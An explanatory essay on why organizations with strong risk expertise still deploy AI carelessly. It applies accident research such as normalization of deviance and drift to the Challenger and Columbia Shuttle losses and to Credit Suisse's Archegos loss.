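# Why organizations with strong risk expertise still deploy AI carelessly

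## What counts as careless, and what accident research offers

Organizations that understand risk well have repeatedly deployed AI systems without precautions they use elsewhere. McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI risk, built an AI platform called Lilli for its own staff. In February 2026, a security start-up found that outsiders could reach parts of Lilli without logging in, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*.

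Ignorance is a poor explanation for a case like that, because requiring a login is one of the most familiar precautions in computing, and a large consultancy requires one for its email. The question is how a competent organization comes to leave it out, and sociologists have asked much the same question about crashes, explosions and meltdowns since the 1970s.

### Careless deployment

Careless deployment means deploying an AI system without a precaution that the organization already knows and uses elsewhere. A deployment can be careless even if it causes no harm and nobody had bad intentions. For example, if a company checks the identity of everyone who opens its payroll system but doesn't check who opens its AI assistant, it has deployed the assistant carelessly, even if no intruder ever gets in. A company that has never protected any of its systems may be in more danger, but its behavior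 is not puzzling in the same way.

The definition compares an organization with its own practice at the time, which gives some protection against hindsight. According to the retrospective *Barry Turner*, the sociologist warned against judging decision-makers too harshly based on what became known later.

Most of the precautions are old, and a few terms cover them. An endpoint is an address at which a program accepts requests from other programs, rather like one service window in a large building. Authentication is the check on who is asking. Access permissions settle what people may read or change once the system knows who they are. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment in which a program can run without touching anything outside, and monitoring means recording what a system does and watching the record for trouble. Sandboxes and monitoring matter especially for AI agents, which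 are AI models that take actions through software tools, often over many steps without a person approving each one. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted the security director Rajat Rai on the McKinsey flaws: "Classic AppSec failures that just happened to reach an AI system." (AppSec is application security.)

Some failures don't count as careless because nobody could have foreseen them. On April 28, 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels, with straps between them to keep any tear short. Engineers also believed, after long laboratory work and decades of flying, that fatigue cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. But under certain conditions, a row of almost invisible cracks between rivets could suddenly join into one crack too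 long for the straps to contain. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one that results from beliefs that are wrong even though they are logical and well founded.

Even in the Aloha case, people argued about blame. US investigators called the airline's maintenance program deficient, and the airline replied that it had met every federal requirement. Carelessness is harder still to judge with AI, because dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) lists this among the problems of governing the most advanced models. But a company can still be careless when a model behaves unexpectedly. If it leaves open a network connection that it normally shuts, that is careless even if nobody expected an agent to use the connection.

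### Expertise without the power to stop

Risk expertise means skilled staff and methods for finding and judging dangers. Consultancies sell it, while banks and technology companies have their own risk and security departments. Frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ researchers who invent ways to test and control those models.

To protect itself, each of these organizations needs stop authority as well as expertise. Stop authority is the recognized power to halt a launch, a test or a training run, and none of the three kinds of expertise provides it. A consultancy's advisers answer to clients, while someone else at the firm is responsible for its own software. Safety researchers can describe a danger in full without changing the decision. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) observes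 that laboratories may document what their red teams (staff who attack a system to expose its faults) find without giving the findings any authority to change the outcome.

The three-lines model is the usual description of in-house departments. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) introduced it in 2013 as the Three Lines of Defense. The first line is the managers and staff who run the business and own the risks their work creates. The second line is specialists in areas such as risk, compliance and information security, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the whole arrangement works and answers to the board instead of to management.

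Under the model, specialists can raise concerns but have very little power to halt anything. Second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", in the words of the IIA's earlier position paper, whatever their reporting lines. Internal auditors protect their independence by staying out of management's decisions, so halting a launch would fall outside their role. That decision belongs to managers and, above them, the board. The law requires some regulated financial institutions to give their risk chiefs direct access to the board, but even there the business managers remain responsible for managing risk.

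The IIA replaced that paper on July 8, 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* (2026). The new text refers to "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", which the governance writer Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, prefers to older language about overseeing the business. He thinks risk staff may recommend a policy, but management and often the board have to approve it. He also doubts that the model changes any decision a board or senior manager would make. The model mostly leaves the decision to stop an AI launch to the people who want the launch.

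### The amoral calculator

An older explanation for why managers allow careless deployments they could stop is that they expect to gain from them. In 1984, Robert Kagan and John Scholz called such a manager an "amoral calculator", someone who breaks a rule unless the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain. An amoral calculator would launch an unreviewed AI tool because the value of using it several months earlier exceeds the likely cost of a breach.

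Some evidence supports the idea that organizational misconduct is a calculated choice. Executives in a price-fixing case among makers of heavy electrical equipment admitted they knew their conduct was illegal and harmful. Ford's documents on the Pinto, a car with a dangerous design, compared the cost of a redesign with the lives it would save. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, reviews these cases and finds the general support thin. Peter Grabosky examined 17 cases of misconduct by public-sector organizations and found a careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Vaughan also points out weaknesses in the studies on both sides. The classic cases rely on what people said afterward, and later surveys spelled out the costs and benefits to respondents, which workplaces seldom do.

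The sociologist Diane Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that her first impression of the 1986 *Challenger* launch was of "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind", but she changed her mind after reading the archives.

The dispute matters because the two accounts call for different remedies. Larger fines should deter managers who calculate that a risk is worth taking, but they will do much less to influence people who no longer see a danger. The calculation can also be innocent, as when a firm judges openly that early use of AI is worth some exposure, and the firm may be right. A memo or testimony in which somebody weighs the risk would help tell these cases apart, but its absence proves little because few managers write such calculations down.

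### How competent organizations come to have accidents

Turner (1976) developed the main alternative to the calculator by reading the public inquiries into three disasters. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* describes an incubation stage, in which events that conflict with an organization's beliefs about danger accumulate unnoticed until one more event sets off the disaster. People miss the signs because their beliefs are rigid, a more visible problem distracts them, they dismiss complaints from outsiders, and they play down a danger as it emerges. Turner held that one person's error rarely produces a disaster without time and the resources of a large organization.

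Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents come without usable warning. They occur in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways operators do not expect, and tightly coupled, so that effects spread too fast for anyone to step in. Downer's example of a complex but loosely coupled system is a university, where physics carries on if the sociology department fails. A nuclear plant has both properties. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a blocked filter, closed backup valves, an indicator light hidden behind a tag and a stuck relief valve, each trivial alone, combined to cause a partial meltdown. Perrow called such accidents "normal", meaning inevitable, but he thought most accidents in risky systems came from a major, preventable failure. An endpoint without authentication is a preventable failure, so very little careless deployment can be excused as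 a normal accident in Perrow's sense.

Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the way a departure from a safety norm comes to look normal because nothing bad has followed. People see evidence of trouble, find a reason to accept it, and carry on "as if nothing were wrong". Every step may pass review. Vaughan attributes this to a culture of production, a set of shared beliefs about cost, schedule and procedure that makes going ahead feel correct before anyone has weighed the decision. Her account differs most sharply from the amoral calculator model in holding that pressure shapes what people notice and want as well as what they choose.

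Theories of drift describe how organizations gradually move toward unsafe practice. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in the 1990s that pressure to reduce cost and effort moves everyday work toward the boundary of safe performance. Sidney Dekker, in *Drift into Failure* (2011), described how organizations under competitive pressure get there through small adaptations, each of which makes the next easier to justify. Scott Snook's related idea of practical drift is the "slow steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedure". *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) uses this idea to explain why an organization with a good record can be unready for an emergency.

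Nearly all of this work starts from failures. Perrow himself remarked that accident investigations leave out systems with the same characteristics that have not failed. This is a serious gap, because if every organization has deadlines and divided departments, finding that they preceded a disaster proves little. High-reliability researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, studied the missing cases, such as aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and power grids that run dangerous technology with few accidents. According to *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018), these organizations study every near miss, consider several interpretations of an event, maintain a small group that always knows the state of the system, and rehearse surprises. A quiet period makes them suspect that they are not looking hard enough. They also give everyone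 the authority to raise an alarm and halt operations.

If the high-reliability school is right, size and technical difficulty do not make carelessness inevitable in an organization. But its findings may hold only for a time. Williams and Yampolskiy report an attempt to reconcile the school with Perrow, according to which an organization's practices are reliable for a while, then gradually slip, until a sudden demand exposes the weakness.

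### Six causes to look for

Barkett and colleagues identify four recurring mechanisms in this literature. They concede that signs of these mechanisms at AI companies are consistent with drift but do not prove it, so the mechanisms are best treated as possible explanations to check case by case.

Production pressure is the push to ship, launch or adopt on schedule, which makes safety work look like delay. Most tellingly, it reverses the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to wait must show that going ahead is dangerous. For example, a team that has promised a customer delivery on Friday might drop its second round of testing, and the one colleague who objects has to justify the objection.

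False assurance from success means treating a lack of accidents so far as stronger evidence of safety than it is. An example is warehouse staff who justify not repairing a forklift's bad brakes by saying they have driven it all year without an accident. If each use of a system has an independent 1% chance of causing an accident, there is still about an 82% chance that twenty uses will pass without one.

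Structural secrecy occurs when division of labor and reporting lines keep warnings from the people who could act on them, even though no one is hiding anything. Specialist language contributes, as do summaries that omit awkward details. For example, a nurse notes in the ward log that a pump keeps failing, but the purchasing office never sees ward logs and orders twenty more.

Independent oversight weakens when the checkers depend on the people they check. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX that the federal regulator nominally oversaw. Inside a firm, the business side has influence because it brings in the profits, and *The three lines of defence*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports the fear that this influence will turn risk managers into "pushovers". Familiarity can also weaken oversight, as when a food inspector who has visited the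 same restaurant for ten years and likes the owner stops checking the cold room.

Two further causes concern how companies organize AI work. One is diffuse ownership, where several teams share an AI system and none is clearly responsible for its security. A complaint can likewise sit for a month in a mailbox shared by three departments because each thinks another is answering it. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) starts from uncertainty about who manages AI risk and proposes the three-lines model as a way to assign the roles. Marks suggests that assigning them may not be simple, because information security staff both run controls and advise others on them, which puts them in two lines at once.

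The remaining cause is that AI teams work outside security governance, the inventories, reviews, approvals and monitoring an organization uses to control the security of its systems. The obvious form is shadow AI, the use of AI tools at work without the organization's approval or knowledge. But an official project that an executive strongly supports can escape review just as completely. For example, a sales department might build a chatbot as a "pilot", which needs no security review, and two years later the whole company is using it.

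## The Space Shuttle losses, 1986 and 2003

NASA lost the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, and each accident killed seven astronauts. Both times, engineers had known for years that a part was not working as designed. NASA also reviewed every launch more thoroughly than all but a few companies attempt. Contractors certified their hardware in writing, and three levels of NASA management then examined the case for flying, with specialists from elsewhere in the program present to criticize it. Diane Vaughan based the theory of normalization of deviance on the *Challenger* accident, so its claims are most detailed and easiest to check there.

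### Burned seals, 1977 to 1985

Two solid rocket boosters helped lift the Shuttle off the pad. The contractor Morton Thiokol made them from steel cylinders stacked end to end, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Each joint between cylinders had a primary rubber O-ring to seal it and a secondary one as a backup, with putty in front to keep hot gas away. Nobody expected the gas to touch the rubber, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

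In a 1977 test, before the Shuttle had flown, Thiokol filled a booster case with pressurized water and found that the joint opened by about a twentieth of an inch. The design analysis had predicted that it would close. An open joint squeezes the O-rings less just when they have to seal. Marshall engineers wrote to their superior that Thiokol's position on the design was "completely unacceptable" and that a leak could be catastrophic. The Commission found no reply. Thiokol doubted the measurements, and in 1985 it and Marshall were still arguing about how far the joint opened. They agreed to settle the dispute with a "referee" test, but had not finished it by *Challenger*'s last flight.

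In December 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, days before the next launch. Many managers still believed the backup ring would work.

Meanwhile, the rings were coming back damaged.

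| Flight | What engineers found afterward | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inch into a primary ring | Left it out of the next top-level flight review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inch, noted that a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inch missing, and accepted some erosion on future flights |
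| January 1985 (rings at 53°F) | Gas had blown past several primary rings, leaving jet-black soot, and had heated a backup ring for the first time | Called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" in substance, and flew on |
| April 1985 | A primary ring at the nozzle had lost 0.171 inch and never sealed, and its backup had eroded too | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

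Each time, the limit moved after the damage had appeared. The margin accepted in 1984 was about 5%, the difference between 0.090 and 0.095 inch. A commissioner later suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, that when damage exceeded the expected maximum, he had waived the limit and decided some margin remained. Mulloy agreed that he had done this for the April 1985 flight.

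One attempt to make the joints safer probably made them worse. Before each flight, technicians blew air between the rings to check for leaks. At low pressure the putty could hide a bad ring, so NASA raised the pressure, but the stronger blast left holes in the putty that focused hot gas on the rubber. The share of flights with damage at the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then, after another pressure increase, to 88%. Both organizations knew about this effect. They kept the higher pressure because they reasonably wanted proof that the primary ring could seal.

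The warnings also lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy. After the cold flight of January 1985, Mulloy took an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a concern to a mid-level review. By the top-level review on February 21, the analysis was down to one page. That page left out temperature and called the risk acceptable partly because of "redundancy", the backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on in 1982. This is a clear case of structural secrecy, because the information was lost through ordinary summarizing at each step.

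Thiokol's engineers were growing more worried. They squeezed O-rings between metal plates, then separated the plates to imitate the joint opening. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, warned his vice president in July 1985 that a failure could kill people. Thiokol set up a task force, but in October one manager began a progress report on its work with the word "HELP!"

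In December 1985, Marshall's engineering director wanted old problems closed, and Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem even though Thiokol was still looking for a solution. Asked why, Thiokol's Brian Russell told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall staff marked the problem closed on January 23, 1986, five days before *Challenger* flew. Mulloy called the entry an error, but because of it, no one raised the launch constraint in the final review.

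### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers asked for a teleconference. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) counts 34 participants in Utah, Alabama and Florida, who could not see the people at the other sites. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which they had flown. Thiokol had never recommended against a launch until then.

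The engineers believed their case was stronger than their charts showed. They had divided up the charts and rushed to finish them, and some of the data contradicted the 53-degree limit. Soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly had seen the recovered parts and knew that the soot from the cold flight was blacker and more extensive, but he told the Rogers Commission that when someone asked for numbers, he had none.

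George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He said the rule might force them to wait until April.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing, using photographs and a sketch, until they saw that nobody was listening. Then Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch. When the line reopened, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

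Boisjoly said that at the meeting "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Flight reviews normally required the contractor to prove that launching was safe. Lund gave the same account from the managers' side ("We had to prove to them that we weren't ready") and said it took him several days to notice the reversal. The reversal probably decided the outcome, because nobody knew whether the rings would seal in such cold, and under the normal rule that uncertainty would have been enough to stop the launch. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have proved that the seal would fail, because damaged seals had held before.

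Better evidence was available, but nobody had put it together. The managers compared only the flights with ring damage, which were scattered between 53°F and 75°F in no obvious pattern. When the undamaged flights are included, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that seven damaged flights would include all four cold ones is about 1 in 300. The cold flights also all came after the increase in leak-test pressure. Of the 15 flights from that point on, six had damage in the joints between cylinders, and the same calculation gives about 1 in 90. The dividing line between cold and warm flights was drawn afterward, which makes both results look stronger than they are, but they are still a strong warning against launching at a temperature more than 20 degrees below anything tried before.

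Thiokol's objections went no higher that night. At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy spoke by telephone with Arnold Aldrich, who ran the Shuttle program, about the ships that would recover the boosters. Mulloy didn't mention the seals because he considered that matter settled at his own level. The launch director, Aldrich and Aldrich's superior at headquarters all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would have stopped the launch if he had known.

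### Did the managers know they were gambling?

Early news reports said that Marshall's managers knew the launch was dangerous and broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. The Commission was more careful but still concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position "in order to accommodate a major customer".

There is plenty of evidence of schedule and commercial pressure. NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, although the Rogers Commission found that nine flights in 1985 had already strained the program. Some contract employees at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. According to interviews with two officials, NASA approved the 1983 waiver so that the next Shuttle could fly, though the man who signed it denied that the two were connected. Thiokol also had a contract to protect, and Boisjoly warned in July 1985 that NASA might give it to a competitor.

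Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that engineers and managers had come to believe the booster joint was safe. Before reading the archives, she had thought the managers knowingly took the risk. Every part of the new vehicle produced surprises, so a burned O-ring did not stand out, and the decision to accept the first damage in 1981 set a precedent. Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* sorts the warnings that followed into three kinds. Mixed signals came when a clean flight followed a damaged one, which suggested that a repair had worked. Weak signals came from conditions that seemed unlikely to return, such as record cold in Florida. Routine signals were so frequent that damage began to seem normal. Reviewers higher up depended on the booster group's own data, so they had little basis for disagreeing.

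On Vaughan's account, people were still following the usual rules on the night before the launch. Marshall's managers demanded numbers because NASA's engineering tradition required them, and the engineers deferred to their managers, as the hierarchy required. No one voiced an objection when the call resumed, so Marshall did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and those engineers did not know that people at the other sites agreed with them and were preparing to cancel the launch.

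Several pieces of testimony fit this reading better than the idea that NASA knowingly gambled. Hardy said he would not overrule the contractor, which would be odd for someone determined to launch. The official who signed the 1983 waiver recalled the boosters as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Even Boisjoly said he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions. NASA also stopped flights for dangers it recognized, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine.

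NASA managers did not always follow the rules, however. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the program office, and Marshall didn't. Vaughan's reading is also harder to apply to the four Thiokol managers, who had just heard their own engineers object. Mason testified that they were reassured by an old test in which a ring sealed with 0.125 inch cut away, but they had no new test to justify changing their minds.

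The two sides disagree less about pressure than it may seem, since Vaughan writes that production pressure "drove the proceedings" that evening. They disagree about whether the managers recognized the danger and accepted it. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, summarizes the Commission as concluding that managers "had known (or should have known)" the joints were hazardous. The evidence that they should have known is much stronger than the evidence that they knew.

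### What 24 safe flights could show

Mulloy's appeal to 24 successful flights sounds persuasive, but the arithmetic is not on his side. Suppose every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)^24. At 95% confidence, the record rules out only those values of *p* for which this chance falls below 5%. The boundary is

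*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117.

Twenty-four flights without a loss are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight, or one loss in every eight or nine launches.

Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Feynman noted that earlier solid rockets had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, and thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable rate for a mature design. Since each Shuttle had two boosters, that rate implies a booster failure on about 1 in 25 flights.

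| Chance of disaster per flight | Where the figure comes from | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8.5 | The 95% limit above | 5% |
| 1 in 25 | Two mature solid rockets | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | NASA's working engineers | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA's managers | 99.98% |

After 24 safe flights, there was still little reason to prefer the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 to the engineers' estimate. Someone who had thought the two equally likely beforehand should then have favored the managers' by odds of only about 1.3 to 1. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk was as low as the managers claimed would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss. The Shuttle eventually flew 135 times, and two of those flights ended in its loss, or about 1 in 68.

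Counting only losses also ignores most of the evidence from the flights. Feynman argued that if the risk was not tiny, troubles and near failures would reveal it long before a disaster did, and the burned rings were such a warning. Officials were instead reassured by them. Erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in a test, so they claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. Its builders meant the beam not to crack at all, so the crack shows that the design has failed and there is no safety factor.

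A near miss can support opposite conclusions. On the April 1985 flight, the primary ring never sealed, but the backup held. An optimist could say that the backup had done its job, but the erosion was almost twice the calculated maximum, so the calculation was wrong, at least for a ring that failed to seal. Marshall decided that a weak leak test had let a bad ring through, so it raised the test pressure. The astronaut Sally Ride, another member of the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that the same result should have cast doubt on the analysis for the other joints, one of which later failed and destroyed *Challenger*.

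### *Columbia*, after the reforms

After 1986, NASA transferred managers or let them retire early, built databases to track recurring faults, opened every level of flight review to engineers and had astronauts sign the final approval to launch. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* also describes measures to reduce the number of Shuttle flights the country needed.

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and hit the front edge of a wing. The damaged wing let in heat on the way home, and the Shuttle broke up. Foam had struck Shuttles many times before, usually chipping some tiles that technicians then replaced, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked several times for satellite photographs of the wing. The mission manager turned them down, sometimes because the request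 had not gone through the proper channels and sometimes because taking pictures would delay the next launch. The manager also thought nothing could be done about any damage. Days after the accident, the Shuttle program manager held up a similar piece of foam and doubted that it was the cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave the organizational causes as much weight as the foam. They included "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices" and barriers that blocked safety information and stifled disagreement. The Board also found that schedule pressure directly affected decisions about the foam strike, which lends some support to the older view of *Challenger* as well.

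The Board traced part of the failure to a reform NASA had only half completed. The Rogers Commission had wanted a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all of NASA's safety staff. NASA created the office, but each space center kept a separate safety organization that reported to the center's director and was funded by the activities it was checking.

Other reforms weakened over time. Budgets fell, a new administrator promoted "faster, better, cheaper" missions, and NASA again cut safety staff and handed more of their work to contractors. The International Space Station brought new deadlines. Each safe return made the cuts look harmless. NASA (2013) has compared its own history to a pendulum that swings toward safety after failures and back when pressure to reduce costs grows. Many NASA employees also believed that the reforms had made it a completely different agency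 from the one that lost *Challenger*, so they had another reason not to look for the old pattern. Vaughan cautions that *Columbia* draws attention to the reforms that failed, while nobody can see any accidents that the others prevented.

*Columbia* appears to confirm Vaughan's theory, but not independently, because Vaughan worked on the Board's staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. But the history of foam strikes and the funding of the safety offices don't depend on the theory, and they are enough to show that expertise and the experience of losing *Challenger* did not protect NASA.

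### Seeing it before the disaster

The main criticism of the concept of normalization of deviance is that people recognize it only after something has gone wrong. Until then, it can look exactly like learning from experience. Engineers who relax a limit because a part has proved tougher in service than they feared are often right, and nobody investigates those decisions.

In 2023, Sedlar and others reviewed 33 studies of normalization in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Barkett and colleagues report that the review found consistent evidence of the same dynamics in every industry. This suggests that the pattern is common, but it is little help in estimating how often the pattern ends in an accident, or how often the relaxed limit was safe. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own cases, which they chose because investigators had documented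 them well.

A better test is to compare NASA with an organization that stayed safe under similar pressures. Vaughan's 2024 paper does this with US air traffic control, which was also short of money and under deadline pressure. When two radar facilities near Boston moved into one large room, controllers could no longer hear each other clearly. They had held a legal right since the 1990s to help design new equipment and working arrangements, and a group of managers, union representatives and controllers redesigned the room. Thiokol's engineers had no comparable right, and four managers could exclude them from the decision. The comparison is suggestive, but the two organizations differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. For instance, controllers handle standard aircraft, while the Shuttle was experimental throughout its life.

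Reviewers can also check a decision to relax a limit before any disaster by asking why it was made. Relaxing a limit is sound engineering if somebody has found the cause of the damage and tested the explanation, but it gives false assurance if the main reason is that the last flight returned safely. The Commission found that before the accident neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed, and a reviewer could have discovered that in 1985.

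## Credit Suisse and Archegos, 2021

In March 2021, the Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion because one client could not pay what it owed. The client, Archegos Capital Management, invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, and had brought the bank about $16 million in revenue the year before. Credit Suisse had much better information about its risk than anyone had before *Challenger*, when nobody knew how the booster seals would behave in extreme cold. Its staff measured the danger from Archegos in dollars every week, and in the eight months before the loss the figure was almost always over the limit.

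The board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. Its lawyers conducted more than 80 interviews, and Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) sets out their findings on who knew what. They found no fraud by the bank's staff and no serious gap in the design of its controls. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article on Risk.net, points out that the lawyers did not discuss the risk reports that US rules require the board or chief executive of a swap-dealing unit to review every quarter. The bank's chief financial officer was also chief executive of both units that held the Archegos trades. The investigation is therefore probably more informative about the bank's middle ranks than about its leadership.

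### A deposit that shrank

Archegos mostly traded through total return swaps, which let a client gain or lose as if it owned shares that the bank holds. Suppose a client wants exposure to $100 of shares. The bank buys the shares, pays the client for any rise in price and collects from the client for any fall. The bank is at risk only if the price falls and the client can't pay, so it takes a deposit at the start, called initial margin. If the shares fall to $70 and the client defaults, the bank loses $10 if the deposit was $20, and $22.50 if it was $7.50.

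Until 2019, Archegos's deposits averaged 20%. Archegos then asked for better terms, and Credit Suisse cut the standard rate to 7.5%. The decision was defensible at the time because Archegos's swaps were mainly bets that shares would fall, which partly offset the shares it had bought with loans from the same bank. By May 2020, the swaps had become bets on rising prices and no longer offset those shares, but the rate remained low.

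The deposits were also fixed in dollars. If $100 of shares doubles in value, a $7.50 deposit then covers less than 4% of the position, and the client can withdraw the $100 gain in cash. Banks usually address this with dynamic margining, which raises the deposit as a position grows or becomes concentrated in a few companies. Credit Suisse already used dynamic margining for the shares it financed with loans to Archegos, where the deposit never fell below 15%. It didn't use it for Archegos's swaps, which makes the case a close financial parallel to careless AI deployment.

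Software was part of the reason, because until September 2020 the bank had no automated way to apply dynamic margining to the swaps of US clients like Archegos. But it moved only four clients to the new system before Archegos defaulted, and 195 in the 90 days afterward.

### Over the limit

Credit Suisse set two main limits on Archegos. The first was $20 million of "potential exposure", a statistical estimate of the most the bank would lose if Archegos defaulted, ignoring the worst 5% of outcomes. The second was an estimated loss of $250 million in a simulated market crash. In the summer of 2020, potential exposure reached $528 million and the estimated crash loss reached $828 million.

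Staff had some reason to doubt the first figure. The bank had changed its model in January 2020, and some alarming results turned out to come from bad data, so staff usually checked a large figure before acting on it. But they trusted the crash test more, and Archegos failed it almost every week from mid-July until the default.

The bank responded largely by relaxing the tests and limits. In September 2020, staff began testing Archegos against a 20% fall in developed markets instead of 30%, and the estimated loss was still almost twice the limit. In October, the credit risk department requested a temporary increase in a separate limit at the UK unit that held the swaps. The bank was closing that unit, and in December it moved the swaps to another unit, where Archegos immediately exceeded a higher limit. Early in 2021, the department lowered Archegos's credit rating and, in the same review,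 raised the $20 million limit to $50 million, although its guideline for clients with the new rating was $10 million.

The department defended the temporary increase partly by noting that Archegos had always paid on time, even in the market turmoil of early 2020. That record was real evidence, but Archegos had built it with much smaller positions. By March 2021, its positions at the bank had reached about $21 billion, more than twice their size six months earlier.

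Credit Suisse had also received a recent warning. In March 2020, a fund called Malachite defaulted and cost the bank $214 million, after bringing in less than $7 million over the whole relationship. Internal auditors found that the bank had paid too little attention to breached limits, relied on fixed deposits and failed to use its right to demand more margin. The bank then created a committee of senior business and risk executives to catch similar cases, though one member later said it had no "teeth". The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, on September 29, 2020. It asked the credit risk department to report any changes and decided to return to Archegos at a later meeting. It set no deadline and did not discuss Archegos again for more than five months.

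### What the bank was willing to ask for

By February 2021, everyone involved agreed that Archegos should post more margin but disagreed widely about how much. The table lists the amounts that came up that February and March, from largest to smallest.

| Extra margin | Where the figure came from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | The rules the bank already applied to Archegos's share loans | The head of the business's own risk team did not pursue it, and the lawyers found no sign that the credit risk department ever heard of it |
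| $1.27 billion | A gentler form of dynamic margining, written for Archegos | Archegos put off answering and canceled three calls |
| $1 billion | The credit risk department's request | The head of the business's risk team objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business" |
| $750 million | The bank's request to Archegos | Archegos refused |
| $500 million | Archegos's counteroffer | Archegos provided it, mostly from spare money it already had at the bank |
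| $250 million | The committee's fallback on March 8 | The bank never collected it |

While the bank waited for an answer on dynamic margining, it paid Archegos $2.4 billion in trading gains. The bank had no legal right to keep that money, but its contract let it demand more initial margin on three days' notice. The business regarded this as a "nuclear" option that could end the relationship and never seriously considered it, although staff had repeatedly cited this right as a reason to be comfortable with the risk.

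Credit Suisse expected about $40 million in revenue from Archegos in 2021. At that rate, it would have needed more than 130 years to earn back the $5.5 billion it lost. Even ignoring the cost of serving the client, the business was worth keeping only if the chance of such a loss was below about 1 in 140 per year. The committee's papers for September 2020 showed that year's revenue as about 1% of the possible loss in a crash.

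An amoral calculator working for the bank should have noticed this. The lawyers' conclusion that nobody fully appreciated how serious the risk was fits the evidence better. Staff may still have made a narrower calculation, that losing the client would hurt the business immediately while a default might never happen.

### Who knew, and who could have stopped it

In the three-lines model, the traders and the business's own risk team were the first line, and the independent credit risk department was the second. The head of the business's risk team died in February 2020. The replacement came from sales, had managed the Archegos account for years and had never worked in risk. That September, the credit analyst who covered Archegos warned a supervisor that everyone likely to stand up to a client had left. "The team is run by a salesperson learning the role," the analyst wrote, and the supervisor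 agreed that the team was not doing enough. The second line was losing experience too. Of the 94 managing directors in the bank's risk function in 2019, 37 had left by the end of March 2021.

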